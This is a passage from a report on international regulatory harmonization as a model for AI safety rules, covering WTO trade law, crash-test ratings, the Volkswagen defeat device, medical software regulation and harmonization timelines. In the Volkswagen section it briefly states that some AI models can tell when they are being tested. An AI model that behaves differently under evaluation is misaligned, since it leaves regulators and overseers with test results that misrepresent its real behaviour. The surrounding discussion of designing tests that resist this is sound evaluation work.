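The inspectors evidently needed more than matching rules, which don't guarantee that a colleague will notice mould behind a machine, or report it when the factory is a major local employer. Watching an inspection gave them some evidence of whether colleagues would notice problems, and the conflict-of-interest rules gave them some reassurance that colleagues would report them. But the FDA saw only a small sample of each country's work, and everyone knew it was watching.

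### Whether an AI model is a good or a service

The TBT Agreement covers goods. A hospital scanner with an AI model inside is a good. If a person in Kenya uses a model on an American server, the company running the model is probably providing a service, which falls under a different WTO treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). The hardest case to classify is a model that customers download and run on their own computer.

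*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, describes the classification as unresolved and a strategic choice, because it determines which rules apply. WTO members have argued over similar questions about software for decades. The IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence* notes that they were still negotiating after 25 years in the WTO programme meant to settle them.

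A government has more freedom under GATS. Many of the agreement's duties apply only to services that a country has promised to open to foreign companies, and it does not require governments to base regulations on international standards. Members only have to take account of the international standards that a country applies when judging whether certain of that country's requirements are acceptable. A doctoral thesis by Soprana concludes that GATS covers AI policies insofar as they affect trade in services, but that its force depends on the type of policy, who carries it out and why, and how the country has classified the service.

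GATS also allows a government to recognize another country's licences or certificates for service suppliers without recognizing every country's. The government must give other countries an adequate opportunity to negotiate similar treatment. A few governments could therefore probably start by accepting each other's certification of AI developers, provided they let other countries show that their certification is as good.

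WTO members have already raised 80 trade concerns focused on AI, according to eTrade for all's summary of the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025). The report suggests that countries could update their GATS commitments to make AI more affordable and inclusive. *How a new generation of trade barriers is reshaping global services* (Stephenson and Li, June 2026) lists regulatory differences over AI among the biggest new barriers to trade in services. A safety regulator might reasonably object to the word "barrier", since some of those differences may protect people.

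The most visible WTO dispute over digital trade is about customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads, and has little bearing on which safety tests a country may require. Members had agreed since 1998 not to charge these duties, but the agreement lapsed on 30 March 2026, when they failed to reach consensus on extending it. By May, 60 members had agreed to ban the duties permanently among themselves.

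### What the security exceptions allow

A government might want to keep a foreign AI model off its market because tests suggest that the model could help someone attack a power grid. Both GATS and the WTO's main treaty on goods, the GATT, let a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in listed situations. These include war or another "emergency in international relations", and cases involving nuclear materials or military supplies.

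Bot Populi, a commentary site on digital policy, calls the exception extremely limited and notes that armies now use AI outside wartime too. The exception also covers other emergencies, which makes it somewhat broader, but a WTO panel held in 2019 that judges can check whether an emergency exists. The United States maintains that each country decides this for itself. After panels rejected its security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, it appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members, so the rulings never took effect.

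If the model counts as a good, the government may not need the exception. The TBT Agreement lists national security among the legitimate aims of a regulation. Its preamble, reproduced in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, recognizes that countries may protect their essential security interests. Members also don't have to disclose information if they consider that doing so would harm those interests. A government could therefore explain a rule in committee without revealing how a model had helped testers design a pathogen.

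*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act before a danger is certain, can help protect AI safety rules from trade claims. It cites Canada's challenge to France's asbestos ban, in which the WTO's Appellate Body said in 2001 that a government may rely in good faith on a respected scientific opinion even if most scientists disagree. This would help a government that restricted a model while experts were still arguing about the danger. But in an earlier case about hormones in beef, the Appellate Body held that the precautionary principle didn't override the explicit terms of the WTO's agreement on food safety. A government would also find it hard to defend a rule that kept out a foreign model but allowed a domestic one with the same test results.

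## Crash ratings and products designed to pass the test

Crash ratings for cars spread around the world without a treaty. An organization that wants to rate cars only has to buy some, crash them and publish the results. But manufacturers know the test in advance and design for it, which may protect people in that crash but do little for them in others.

### From a crash to a number of stars

NHTSA, the American vehicle safety agency, ran the first tests of its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) in 1978. American law required cars to protect people in a 30 mph frontal crash. NCAP tests drove them into a wall at 35 mph, which involves 36% more energy and makes the differences between cars easier to see. NCAP has no pass mark, so a car that does badly stays on sale, but buyers can look up the result.

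GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a report by the US Congress's auditors, explains how the scoring worked at the time. Sensors in the dummies measured the forces on the head and chest, and NHTSA used data on human injuries to convert each force into a chance of serious injury. If a driver had a 4% chance of a serious head injury and a 9% chance of a serious chest injury, the chance of at least one was 1 − (0.96 × 0.91), or about 12.6%, which earned four stars.

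| Stars | Chance of serious injury, frontal crash | Chance of serious injury, side crash |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% or less | 5% or less |
| 4 | 11–20% | 6–10% |
| 3 | 21–35% | 11–20% |
| 2 | 36–45% | 21–25% |
| 1 | 46% or more | 26% or more |

NHTSA has since changed the method to count more types of injury. In the frontal test, hitting a wall is like hitting an identical car head-on, so buyers could only compare frontal ratings between vehicles of the same class and within 250 pounds of each other. A small five-star car may still protect its driver poorly in a crash with a large four-star pickup.

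### How the ratings spread

Australia started a crash-rating programme in 1992, Japan in 1995 and Europe in 1997, according to MarkLines' *NCAP (New Car Assessment Program) Overview and Trends*. These programmes copied the American star ratings but chose their own tests. For example, Euro NCAP took a frontal test from European law and ran it at a higher speed. In this test, only part of the car's front hits the barrier. Newer programmes often refer to Euro NCAP's methods.

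The ratings programmes also differ in who runs and funds them. The US government runs and pays for its own programme, which cost $7.7 million in 2004. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars separately. Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support Euro NCAP. Japan's government pays for its programme, and the committee in charge includes the car industry. According to IIHS's *Safety gains aren't global*, the charity Global NCAP has helped poorer regions set up programmes since 2011 and gets most of its money from the FIA Foundation.

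Ratings could spread this easily because no government had to give up control over which cars to allow. For the same reason, a bad rating doesn't take a car off the market. When Latin NCAP began testing in 2010, many cars failed its frontal test although their makers regularly earned five stars in Europe. Some had the same name as a European model but a weaker body and less safety equipment. The best-selling Chevrolet Onix later went from zero stars to five, as *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless* reports, but other cars in the region have continued to get zero stars.

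### Five stars from whom, and when?

By 2004 more than 95% of the cars in NHTSA's new crash tests got four or five stars, so the ratings gave buyers little help and manufacturers little reason to improve. IIHS's side test still found large differences. NHTSA had given four or five stars to 21 of the 27 vehicles that IIHS rated "poor", its lowest rating. IIHS used a barrier as high as the front of an SUV and counted head injuries, while NHTSA used a lower barrier and left head injuries out of its star ratings. A government that accepted star ratings from abroad would need to know which crash test they were based on.

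Euro NCAP avoids the American problem by making its tests harder. It added a full-width frontal crash in 2015, according to The AA's *Euro NCAP*, and a moving barrier in 2020 to check whether large cars endanger people in smaller ones. Since 2023, only cars with a system that detects children left inside have been able to get full marks, Auto Express' *What is Euro NCAP* reports. Euro NCAP also drops tests that have become unnecessary. It no longer tests for electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, because EU law has required it in new cars since 2014 (SWOV's *Safe passenger cars*). It publishes its plans years ahead so that manufacturers can prepare.

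A five-star car from 2012 might earn fewer stars under today's tests. Ratings expire after six years for this reason, according to Capital One's *What Is Euro NCAP, And What Does Its Crash Testing Mean*. The average rating fell from 4.82 stars in 2009 to 4.65 in 2019, although cars had become safer. Bäumer, Hautzinger and Pfeiffer's *Method Development Study on Generating a Safety Performance Indicator* aimed to track the safety of German cars over time, so it couldn't use the published stars. Experts first had to estimate how each change to the tests had affected the scores, then convert the old results to the 2020 rules.

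### Do better ratings mean fewer deaths?

In *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues studied about 200,000 two-car crashes reported to the Swedish police. They compared injuries in each rated car with injuries in the car it hit, which helps account for how violent the crash was. The risk of death was 40% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars (plus or minus 16 percentage points), and the risk of serious or fatal injury was 22% lower (plus or minus 4).

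Bäumer and colleagues point out some weaknesses in the Swedish study. Five-star cars collided with a different mix of cars than two-star cars did, for example in weight. The Swedish researchers also didn't make full use of the pairing in their calculations, which may have led them to underestimate the effect. And crashes between two cars show little about what happens when a car hits a tree.

American results point the same way but are less precise. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) looked at head-on crashes between vehicles that IIHS had rated. The driver's odds of dying were about 74% lower in a vehicle rated good than in one rated poor, with a plausible range of 28% to 91%. The IIHS ratings may also be less reliable for choosing between two particular models than for comparing large groups of cars, as Lie and Tingvall (2002)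 warned about Euro NCAP ratings.

These studies suggest that the tests measure something real, but they don't show that publishing the results made cars safer, because safety laws and technology improved over the same years. Euro NCAP estimates that it helped save more than 78,000 lives in its first 20 years, but any such estimate depends on a guess about what manufacturers would have done without the program.

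Better evidence comes from a crash test that no law required. In 2012 IIHS introduced the small overlap test, in which a car hits a barrier at 40 mph with only the outer 25% of its front, as if the driver had clipped a tree. This type of crash misses the main energy-absorbing structures. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those earned a good rating afterwards, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). IIHS researchers later estimated that drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of those rated poor. The benefit is modest, but the test almost certainly caused many of the design changes.

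### The side nobody tested

IIHS originally ran the small overlap test only on the driver's side, because every car has a driver but not always a passenger. In 2016 it ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had good ratings for the driver's side.

| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
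| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

In the RAV4, the crash pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the door came open. In the Rogue, the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. With the bumper covers removed, engineers could see that both vehicles were built differently on the left and right. The Forester and the CX-5 looked the same on both sides but still did much worse on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side only.

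None of this was illegal, and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014, and a buyer who saw a good rating had no reason to suspect that it applied only to the driver's seat.

The institute also repeated its older moderate overlap test, which involves 40% of the car's front, on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well. According to IIHS, this was because manufacturers sell many of these models worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run the same test on that side, where their drivers sit. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so manufacturers had no similar reason to strengthen both sides. American passengers had therefore been protected by a difference between countries' tests that looks like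 wasteful duplication.

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. None of the midsize cars in the first group had a poor or marginal structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). Five of the seven small SUVs in a 2018 group earned good ratings, AutoGuide's *IIHS Evaluates Seven Small SUVs in New Crash Test* (2018) reports. The Ford Escape, which Ford had strengthened only on the driver's side for the 2017 model year, earned a poor rating.

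### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Manufacturers designed the SUVs to do well in the crash test, but the SUVs couldn't change when a test began, as Volkswagen's diesel cars could. Volkswagen's software compared the steering wheel position, speed and other readings with the pattern of a laboratory emissions test. If they matched, the car ran its pollution controls fully, and otherwise it reduced them. Regulators call such software or equipment a defeat device. Some AI models can also tell when they are being tested.

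It came to light because the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road. The team had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The team fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove set routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*.

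One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit (WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015)). The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so ordinary driving alone couldn't explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions. But the measurements didn't prove that Volkswagen had cheated. For more than a year, the company blamed technical problems, until further tests by regulators ruled out its explanations and it admitted using the software. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced the violation in September 2015.

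By then ICCT (2014) had combined the American measurements with road tests of European cars. The 15 modern diesel cars covered about 6,400 kilometres in 97 trips and on average emitted about seven times the European limit. In a later review of European cars from before road tests became compulsory, ICCT found "suspicious" emissions in 77 to 100% of the tests and vehicle averages it examined, which it considers a sign of probable defeat devices. But ICCT set the thresholds for "suspicious" itself, and manufacturers have argued that they reduced emission controls to protect the engine, which EU law allows in some circumstances.

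The problem spread across Europe because each EU country had to admit cars that another had approved. Repeating the laboratory test wouldn't have helped those countries, because the software would have detected that test too. About 8.5 million of the affected Volkswagen cars were in the EU.

Getting a fault corrected also depended mainly on the authority that had approved the car. In 2016 Germany accused Fiat of selling diesel cars that turned down their pollution controls after 22 minutes, while the official test lasted about 20. Italy had approved the cars and maintained that they were legal, so Germany could do little except ask the European Commission to mediate.

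### Making a test harder to design for

Changing the test conditions without warning would have helped in both cases. IIHS could have chosen the side at random before each crash, and manufacturers would have had to strengthen both. But to compare models fairly, the institute would then have to crash each one on both sides and pay for the extra cars. A Euro NCAP rating already uses about seven vehicles.

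The EU accepted some loss of comparability when it introduced road tests for new types of car in 2017. Each trip has to stay within broad limits on conditions such as speed, temperature and altitude, but trips still vary. Partly because of this variation and the lower accuracy of portable equipment, the EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. Road tests can therefore identify cars that pollute far too much, but they are poor at ranking cars with similar emissions.

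Regulators can also test cars that people already own, which shows whether pollution controls still work after years of driving. A bad result may come from poor maintenance, so regulators need to test several cars of each model to tell whether the model itself is at fault. Since 2020, EU countries have had to check a minimum number of vehicles on their markets each year, including ones approved elsewhere, and the Commission can test cars and order recalls itself. A country can therefore accept a foreign approval and still look for faults later.

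NHTSA buys its test cars from dealers, which stops manufacturers from sending in specially prepared ones. This also makes ratings easier to compare, because every model is tested in the form customers buy. The main drawback, besides the price of the car, is that testers have to wait until it goes on sale. Buying from dealers wouldn't have exposed Volkswagen, though, because the company put its test-detecting software in the cars it sold to everyone.

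Regularly revising a crash test gives manufacturers a new target once most cars do well. When IIHS introduced a tougher side test in 2021, only one of the first 20 small SUVs tested got a good rating (IIHS, *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test*, 2021). However, revision makes old and new results hard to compare, and manufacturers need notice. Some complained to GAO that programmes in Europe and Australia had given them only six months' notice. More notice gives them time to make real improvements, but also to design for the new test.

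Testers can rank products with a published test and also check a random few under conditions they haven't announced. If a product does much worse under those conditions, its published score isn't a good guide to how it will behave in use. When testers revise the published test, they can run some products through both versions so that others can work out how the old scores relate to the new ones.

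## Regulating a product that keeps changing: medical software

Unlike a car's frame, software can change within a week of a regulator approving it. Medical device regulators face this problem because a program that reads scans or calculates insulin doses can itself be a medical device. In the 2010s, they agreed on what counts as such software and how to rank its risks. In August 2026, they published common principles for approving some updates in advance.

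### Four documents from a forum of regulators

Device regulators began harmonizing their rules in the early 1990s through the Global Harmonization Task Force, which also included manufacturers. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) replaced it about 20 years later. Auriga's *International Framework for Regulating Software as a Medical Device* calls the forum the task force's "regulators-only" successor. Companies can comment on drafts but, unlike drug makers at the ICH, they don't have seats. Many countries adopt or adapt the forum's voluntary guidance, according to the industry association APACMed (2025).

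In 2013, the forum started by defining "software as a medical device" as software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware medical device. An app that looks for strokes on brain scans counts, even if it runs on an ordinary hospital server. The program that controls an infusion pump doesn't, because it is part of the pump. Much depends on the intended use, meaning the purpose reflected in the manufacturer's specifications, instructions and other information.

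The second document, IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), ranks software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output influences decisions about care. Category IV has the greatest potential impact.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives the next step in care | Output only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
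| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software drives care if, for example, it sorts patients by urgency or helps a doctor reach a diagnosis. It merely informs care if nobody would act on its output immediately or in the near term. If the manufacturer names several conditions, the software gets the highest category that any of them would give it. The category doesn't depend on how the software works, so a simple formula and a neural network that do the same job get the same category.

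A third document, published in 2015, applied quality management to how a company designs, tests, releases and maintains software. The fourth covered clinical evaluation, and the FDA also issued it as guidance, titled *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017). It calls for three kinds of evidence. The maker of the stroke app would have to show that the blocked arteries the app looks for are linked to strokes, that the software processes scans correctly, and that its output is useful for the patients it is meant for.

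### One stroke app, three classifications

Suppose the app checks each brain scan for a blocked artery and alerts a specialist if it finds one. A radiologist still reads every scan in the usual order. The condition is critical and the app sorts patients by urgency, so it falls in Category III of the grid. If doctors instead based treatment on the app's diagnosis, it would be in Category IV.

The EU based its software rule, Rule 11, on the grid but worded it differently. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause serious harm or surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The rule doesn't distinguish between driving a decision and making it. A table in the European Commission's 2019 guidance translates the grid into EU classes and puts the alert app in class IIb. But a missed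 stroke can leave a patient permanently disabled, so a strict reader of Rule 11 could put the app in class III.

In the United States, the app is in class II, the middle of three classes. The FDA created a category for this kind of software in February 2018, when it authorized ContaCT, an app made by Viz.AI. Makers of similar apps can now get clearance by showing that their app is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

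| Scheme | Class of the alert app | Highest class in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| IMDRF grid | III | IV |
| EU, using the guidance table | IIb | III |
| EU, reading Rule 11 strictly | III | III |
| United States | II | III |

The argument for putting the app in a middle risk class is that the radiologist reads the scan anyway, so a missed alert leaves the patient no worse off than before the hospital bought the app. This holds only if staff don't start to take the absence of an alert as a sign that the scan is normal. The class affects how much outside review the product gets. In the EU, a private notified body checks the technical documents for every class III device but only for a sample of class IIb devices.

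The schemes also differ for low-risk software. One of the grid's examples in Category I is an app that analyses eye images to guide the next test for astigmatism. The Commission's table puts software in that cell in class IIa, which a notified body must certify, while makers of most class I devices can certify their products themselves.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Rule 11 to follow the grid more closely. Commission policy officer Nada Alkhayat said it was "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words", as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*. The law firm Gleiss Lutz expects software to be generally in class I under the proposal, while Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* expects almost all of it to be in class IIa or above. Both could be right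 if class I is the default but the exceptions cover nearly all software. The industry group COCIR complains in its position paper *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that words such as "inform" and "drive" remain too open to interpretation. The European Parliament was still working on the proposal in July 2026, when its rapporteur suggested more than 130 amendments, according to Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision*.

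The forum warned in 2014 that its grid was not a regulatory classification and that countries would need to do more work to align their rules with it. More than a decade later, countries use the same two questions that underlie the grid but answer them differently.

### Approving changes before the maker makes them

A company that wants to retrain its stroke app on new scans would normally need a fresh review if the change could significantly affect safety or performance. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the regulator review certain changes in advance. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) divides the plan into three parts:

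- The description of changes lists what the company plans to change and why. It also covers whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether updates install automatically.
- The change plan sets out the test data, the methods and the results that a new version must achieve. It also covers how the company will release the update and tell users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

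For example, the company might plan to retrain the app to work better on scans from a new type of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 90% of blocked arteries in scans that weren't used for training, and to do no worse than before on scans from older scanners. If the new version passes, the company can release it without asking the regulator again. If it fails, the company must record the failure and keep the old version in use.

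| Change to the stroke app | New review? |
|---|---|
| Retraining for a new scanner, as described in the plan | No, if it passes the agreed tests |
| Retraining that fails those tests | The company can't release it under the plan |
| Lowering the required detection rate from 90% to 85% | Usually, because the plan itself has changed |
| Detecting brain tumours as well | Yes, because the intended use has changed |

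The tests need careful design because an inadequate version can pass by luck. Suppose the company tests a new version on 200 scans with blocked arteries, and the version must find at least 180 of them to pass. A version that finds only 87% in the long run would still pass about 12% of the time. If the company trained five such versions and tested each on 200 new scans, the chance that at least one would pass would be close to 50%. A regulator should therefore want to know about every attempt, not just the successful one.

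Small losses can also add up. If the plan lets each update be two percentage points less sensitive than the last, five updates could lower the app's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. The forum advises comparing each updated version with the version that has none of the changes, and assessing the cumulative effect where possible. This is probably the document's most useful detail for anyone writing rules about software that changes often.

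Approving a plan for future changes saves regulators from reviewing each update but gives them more work at the start. Some have a legal deadline for reviewing a device, which stays the same when the application includes a plan. Companies can avoid delaying their first launch by submitting the plan later, with the first change that needs approval. The forum also suggests limiting plans to a small number of changes. A company would have trouble saying in advance how to test every improvement it might make.

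### Which countries accept the plans

The United States moved first. A 2022 law explicitly authorized the FDA to accept change control plans, although the agency had already allowed some, as *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) explains. The FDA issued guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and another version in August 2025. *FDA finalizes predetermined change control plans* (Boyle, 2024) reported the first version as final, while *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) calls the second final.

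The American, Canadian and British regulators also agreed on five principles for such plans (AI Standards Hub, *Frameworks and principles*). Canada included the plans in guidance published in April 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Health Canada Machine Learning Medical Device (MLMD) Pre-Market Guidance*). Japan has had a similar procedure since 2020. The EU's December 2025 proposal would let a notified body agree on a plan with the manufacturer, RAPS reports, but the proposal isn't law yet.

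One plan may not work in all these markets. Countries differ on which software changes need approval, so a change that belongs in the American plan might not need approval elsewhere. Some countries may not allow versions adapted to a single hospital. A country that relies on another's approval also has to decide whether to accept only the version the foreign regulator examined or also the future versions the plan allows.

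The forum has moved faster on general principles for machine learning. In January 2025 it published ten principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (IMDRF, 2025). They were practically identical to those American, Canadian and British regulators had issued in 2021, according to *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025). The larger group thus adopted a smaller group's text a little over three years later. That was easier than agreeing on Rule 11, presumably because a principle such as understanding the intended use doesn't put any product in a stricter class.

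On the same day, the forum published a longer document on the risks of medical software that builds on the 2014 grid (IMDRF, 2025). It lists product features that can create or change a hazard, so it can cover risks that the grid's two questions leave out. A working group chaired by American and British officials then drafted IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), which covers an AI device from development through monitoring in hospitals to withdrawal from use.

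### One audit for several regulators

A change control plan relies on the company to run the agreed tests properly and hold back any update that fails them. Regulators therefore need some assurance about how the company works, and the Medical Device Single Audit Program provides part of it. The regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States use its audits, which began with a pilot in 2014 and became a full programme in 2017.

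The company hires an auditing organization that the regulators have recognized. The auditors check the company's quality system against ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers, and against the extra requirements of each country where the company sells. For example, they look at how the company designs products, handles complaints and controls changes. The cycle lasts three years, with a full audit at the start and smaller ones each year. If the auditors find a very serious problem, such as fraud or a threat to public health, they must alert the regulators within five working days.

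Each regulator decides for itself how to use the report. Canada requires a certificate from the programme for all but the lowest-risk devices. The FDA accepts the reports in place of its own routine inspections but can still inspect a company when it suspects a problem. No regulator has to approve a product because another has. The EU observes the programme but doesn't take part.

This form of sharing is narrower than recognizing approvals and avoids much of the argument over who decides what is safe. As with laboratory tests, the manufacturer chooses and pays the auditor, so the regulators assess the auditing organizations and watch some of their audits. But the audits cover a company's procedures, so a good result doesn't show that its stroke app finds strokes.

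### Thin evidence behind many AI devices

The clinical evidence for many AI devices is hard to find. Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 FDA-authorized AI devices in a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper. They found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%), and only 22 had gone through a randomized trial. A 2025 *JAMA Network Open* study of 903 devices found public descriptions of a clinical performance study for only 56%.

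The 40% or more of devices in these figures may still be useful. The FDA may have seen unpublished data, and software that measures the size of an organ may not need a trial. But a foreign regulator or hospital that relies on the FDA's decision can't check unpublished data. The equivalence route can also let a new product onto the market largely because it resembles an older one, which may itself have had little evidence behind it.

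Another 2025 study, in *JAMA Health Forum*, counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. These early recalls suggest that better testing beforehand would have caught some faults, although they also mean that someone was looking for faults after the devices were sold.

Even good accuracy figures don't show whether patients benefit. Viz.AI's application for ContaCT included a study of 300 past scans, which could measure how often the app was right but not whether patients got treatment sooner. In a randomized trial at four Houston-area hospitals, published in 2023, similar software cut the time from arrival to the start of the clot-removal procedure by about 11 minutes. Such trials are therefore feasible, but regulators seldom require them.

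### Models without a single intended use

Software's intended use determines whether it is a medical device, which category it belongs to, what evidence it needs and which changes a plan may include. A general-purpose AI model can summarize a contract or interpret a patient's symptoms. If its developer doesn't offer it for medical purposes, it will usually fall outside the forum's definition, even if millions of people ask it about their health.

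If the developer did claim that the model could help with any illness, its most critical use would determine its category in the grid, possibly Category IV. The developer would need clinical evidence for an almost unlimited range of conditions. Regulators could instead review separate products built on the model, such as a tool that drafts discharge letters. Each product would have its own intended use and tests.

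But the company that makes the discharge tool may not control the model it runs on. If the model's developer replaces it with a new version, the company may not know what has changed, so it can't describe the change in advance as a PCCP requires. The company could keep using the old version for as long as the developer offers it, or promise to repeat its tests before switching. Those tests would cover discharge letters, so they could miss a change in how the model responds when a doctor asks it something else.

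## How long harmonization took

Medical device regulators agreed on what counts as medical software within about two years of founding their forum. Vehicle regulators took almost 60 years to go from recognizing approvals of parts to recognizing approvals of whole cars. These figures can mislead because founding a regime, adding one test method to it and bringing in another country take very different amounts of time.

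### Founding a regime

| Regime | Start of joint work | First agreed method or guideline | First duty or practice of recognition | Extension beyond the founders | Years from the start to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD chemicals | 1971 | 1981 | 1981: duty to accept data | 1997: procedure for non-members | 10, 10, 26 |
| Medicines (ICH) | 1990 | 1991: agreement to drop the LD50 test | 2003: same dossier format in all three regions | 2014: Canada and Switzerland join the steering committee | 1, 13, 24 |
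| Vehicles (1958 Agreement) | 1952 | 1960: headlamps | 1959: duty to accept approvals | 1998: Japan joins | 8, 7, 46 |
| GHS | 1992 | 2001: OECD criteria for health and environmental hazards | None | 2003: UN edition for all countries | 9, –, 11 |
| Medical software | 2011 | 2013: definition | 2014: pilot of shared audits | 2025: whole forum adopts principles from three regulators | 2, 3, 14 |

Recognition means something different in each row. The OECD's binding rules on inspecting laboratories came only in 1989, so 18 years may be a fairer figure for how long its system took to build. The duty to accept vehicle approvals took effect in June 1959, according to UNECE, about a year before the first Regulation existed. The duty covered only parts and systems until July 2018, when Regulation No. 0 extended it to whole vehicles. ICH regulators have never had to accept each other's approvals.

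The starting dates are debatable too. The OECD spent its first years on individual substances such as mercury and turned to common test methods only in the mid-1970s, so the methods took closer to five years than ten. The ICH and the device forum look quick partly because the ICH built on the European Commission's earlier work on drugs, and the forum built on the Global Harmonization Task Force's earlier work on devices.

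### Adding one test method

Projects typically stay on the OECD's work plan for one to three years, according to the animal-protection council ICAPO (2026). Comparing the project start years listed in the work plan (OECD, 2024) with later announcements shows a wider range.

| Project | Entered the work plan | Finished | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of tests for eye damage from solids | 2023 | 2024 | 1 |
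| OptiSafe, an eye irritation test | 2022 | 2024 | 2 |
| KeraSkin, a test for skin damage triggered by light | 2024 | 2026 | 2 |
| α-Sens, a skin allergy test | 2023 | 2026 | 3 |
| Test for chemicals that act on a stress hormone receptor | 2022 | 2026 | 4 |
| Test for effects on liver enzymes | 2021 | 2026 | 5 |
| Dustiness of nanomaterials | 2019 | 2026 | 7 |
| ToxTracker, a test for damage to genes | 2017 | 2026 | 9 |

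The four quickest projects each added to an existing guideline. The other four needed new guidelines and took four to nine years. The end dates come from the US National Toxicology Program (NTP), Slankster-Schmierer, and Bergeson and Hutton's *OECD Issues Two New Test Guidelines for Nanomaterials* (2026).

The table probably makes the process look faster than it is, since it leaves out projects that haven't finished. A field test on earthworms entered the plan in 2013 and still had no guideline in July 2024. The liver enzyme test was also a restart of an older project, so its five years don't include the European Commission's earlier work.

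Scientists usually start work long before a project reaches the work plan. *Scientific concepts and methods for moving persistence assessments into the 21st century* estimates that adoption takes at least two years even if a method needs no further validation, and that full development often takes more than ten. Some non-animal methods took up to 20 years to go from invention to regulatory acceptance, according to *New approach methodologies in human regulatory toxicology*. A test for dangerous AI capabilities could go out of date several times in that period.

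A new method can move faster if its developers have prepared it well. Jacobs, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology*, give the example of the kDPRA, a skin allergy test that measures how quickly a chemical reacts with a protein fragment. Its ring trial and formal adoption took three years in total. Jacobs and colleagues think delays often come at the start, when developers send a method to other laboratories before it works reliably in their own. But adoption can be slow even when the laboratory work is good. The experiments for a test on fish gill cells took less than two years, in 2015 and 2016, and the OECD adopted it in 2021.

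Many of the delays in the OECD plan have mundane causes. In one project, a laboratory couldn't get its cells to produce enough hormone, and the national coordinators eventually agreed to continue with two laboratories instead of three. A shortage of commercial test kits held up another project. For a water plant test, the draft had to wait partly because OECD staff were fully booked for half of 2024. More money would shorten some of these delays without making the validation less strict.

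### Guidelines for medicines and amendments for vehicles

An ICH guideline usually takes about three to five years. In 2022 the ICH planned to spend three to four years on a guideline about using mathematical models in drug development (Eglovitch, 2022, *ICH plans model-informed drug development guideline in 3-4 years*). The draft came out for public consultation in November 2024 (RAPS, *ICH touts significant milestones reached this year*), about two and a half years after the plan.

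Another guideline, on measuring drugs in blood samples, had been in progress since late 2016, according to RAPS's *ICH updates what's coming in 2019 and beyond*. The ICH adopted it in May 2022. An addition to the guideline on running clinical trials was faster, taking from 2014 to 2016. The new approach to cancer tests in rats took about ten years, because regulators tried it out on new drugs first.

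The FDA tells its staff that the experts can't finish a guideline if any region takes a long time to publish the draft for comment. The FDA itself published the new draft on the quality part of the dossier five months after Britain did.

The treaty on vehicle rules sets a minimum time for amendments. An amendment to a UN Regulation goes through a working party, which meets twice a year, and then to WP.29, which meets three times a year. Governments then have six months to object, so even an amendment that everybody supports probably takes about a year from the first meeting.

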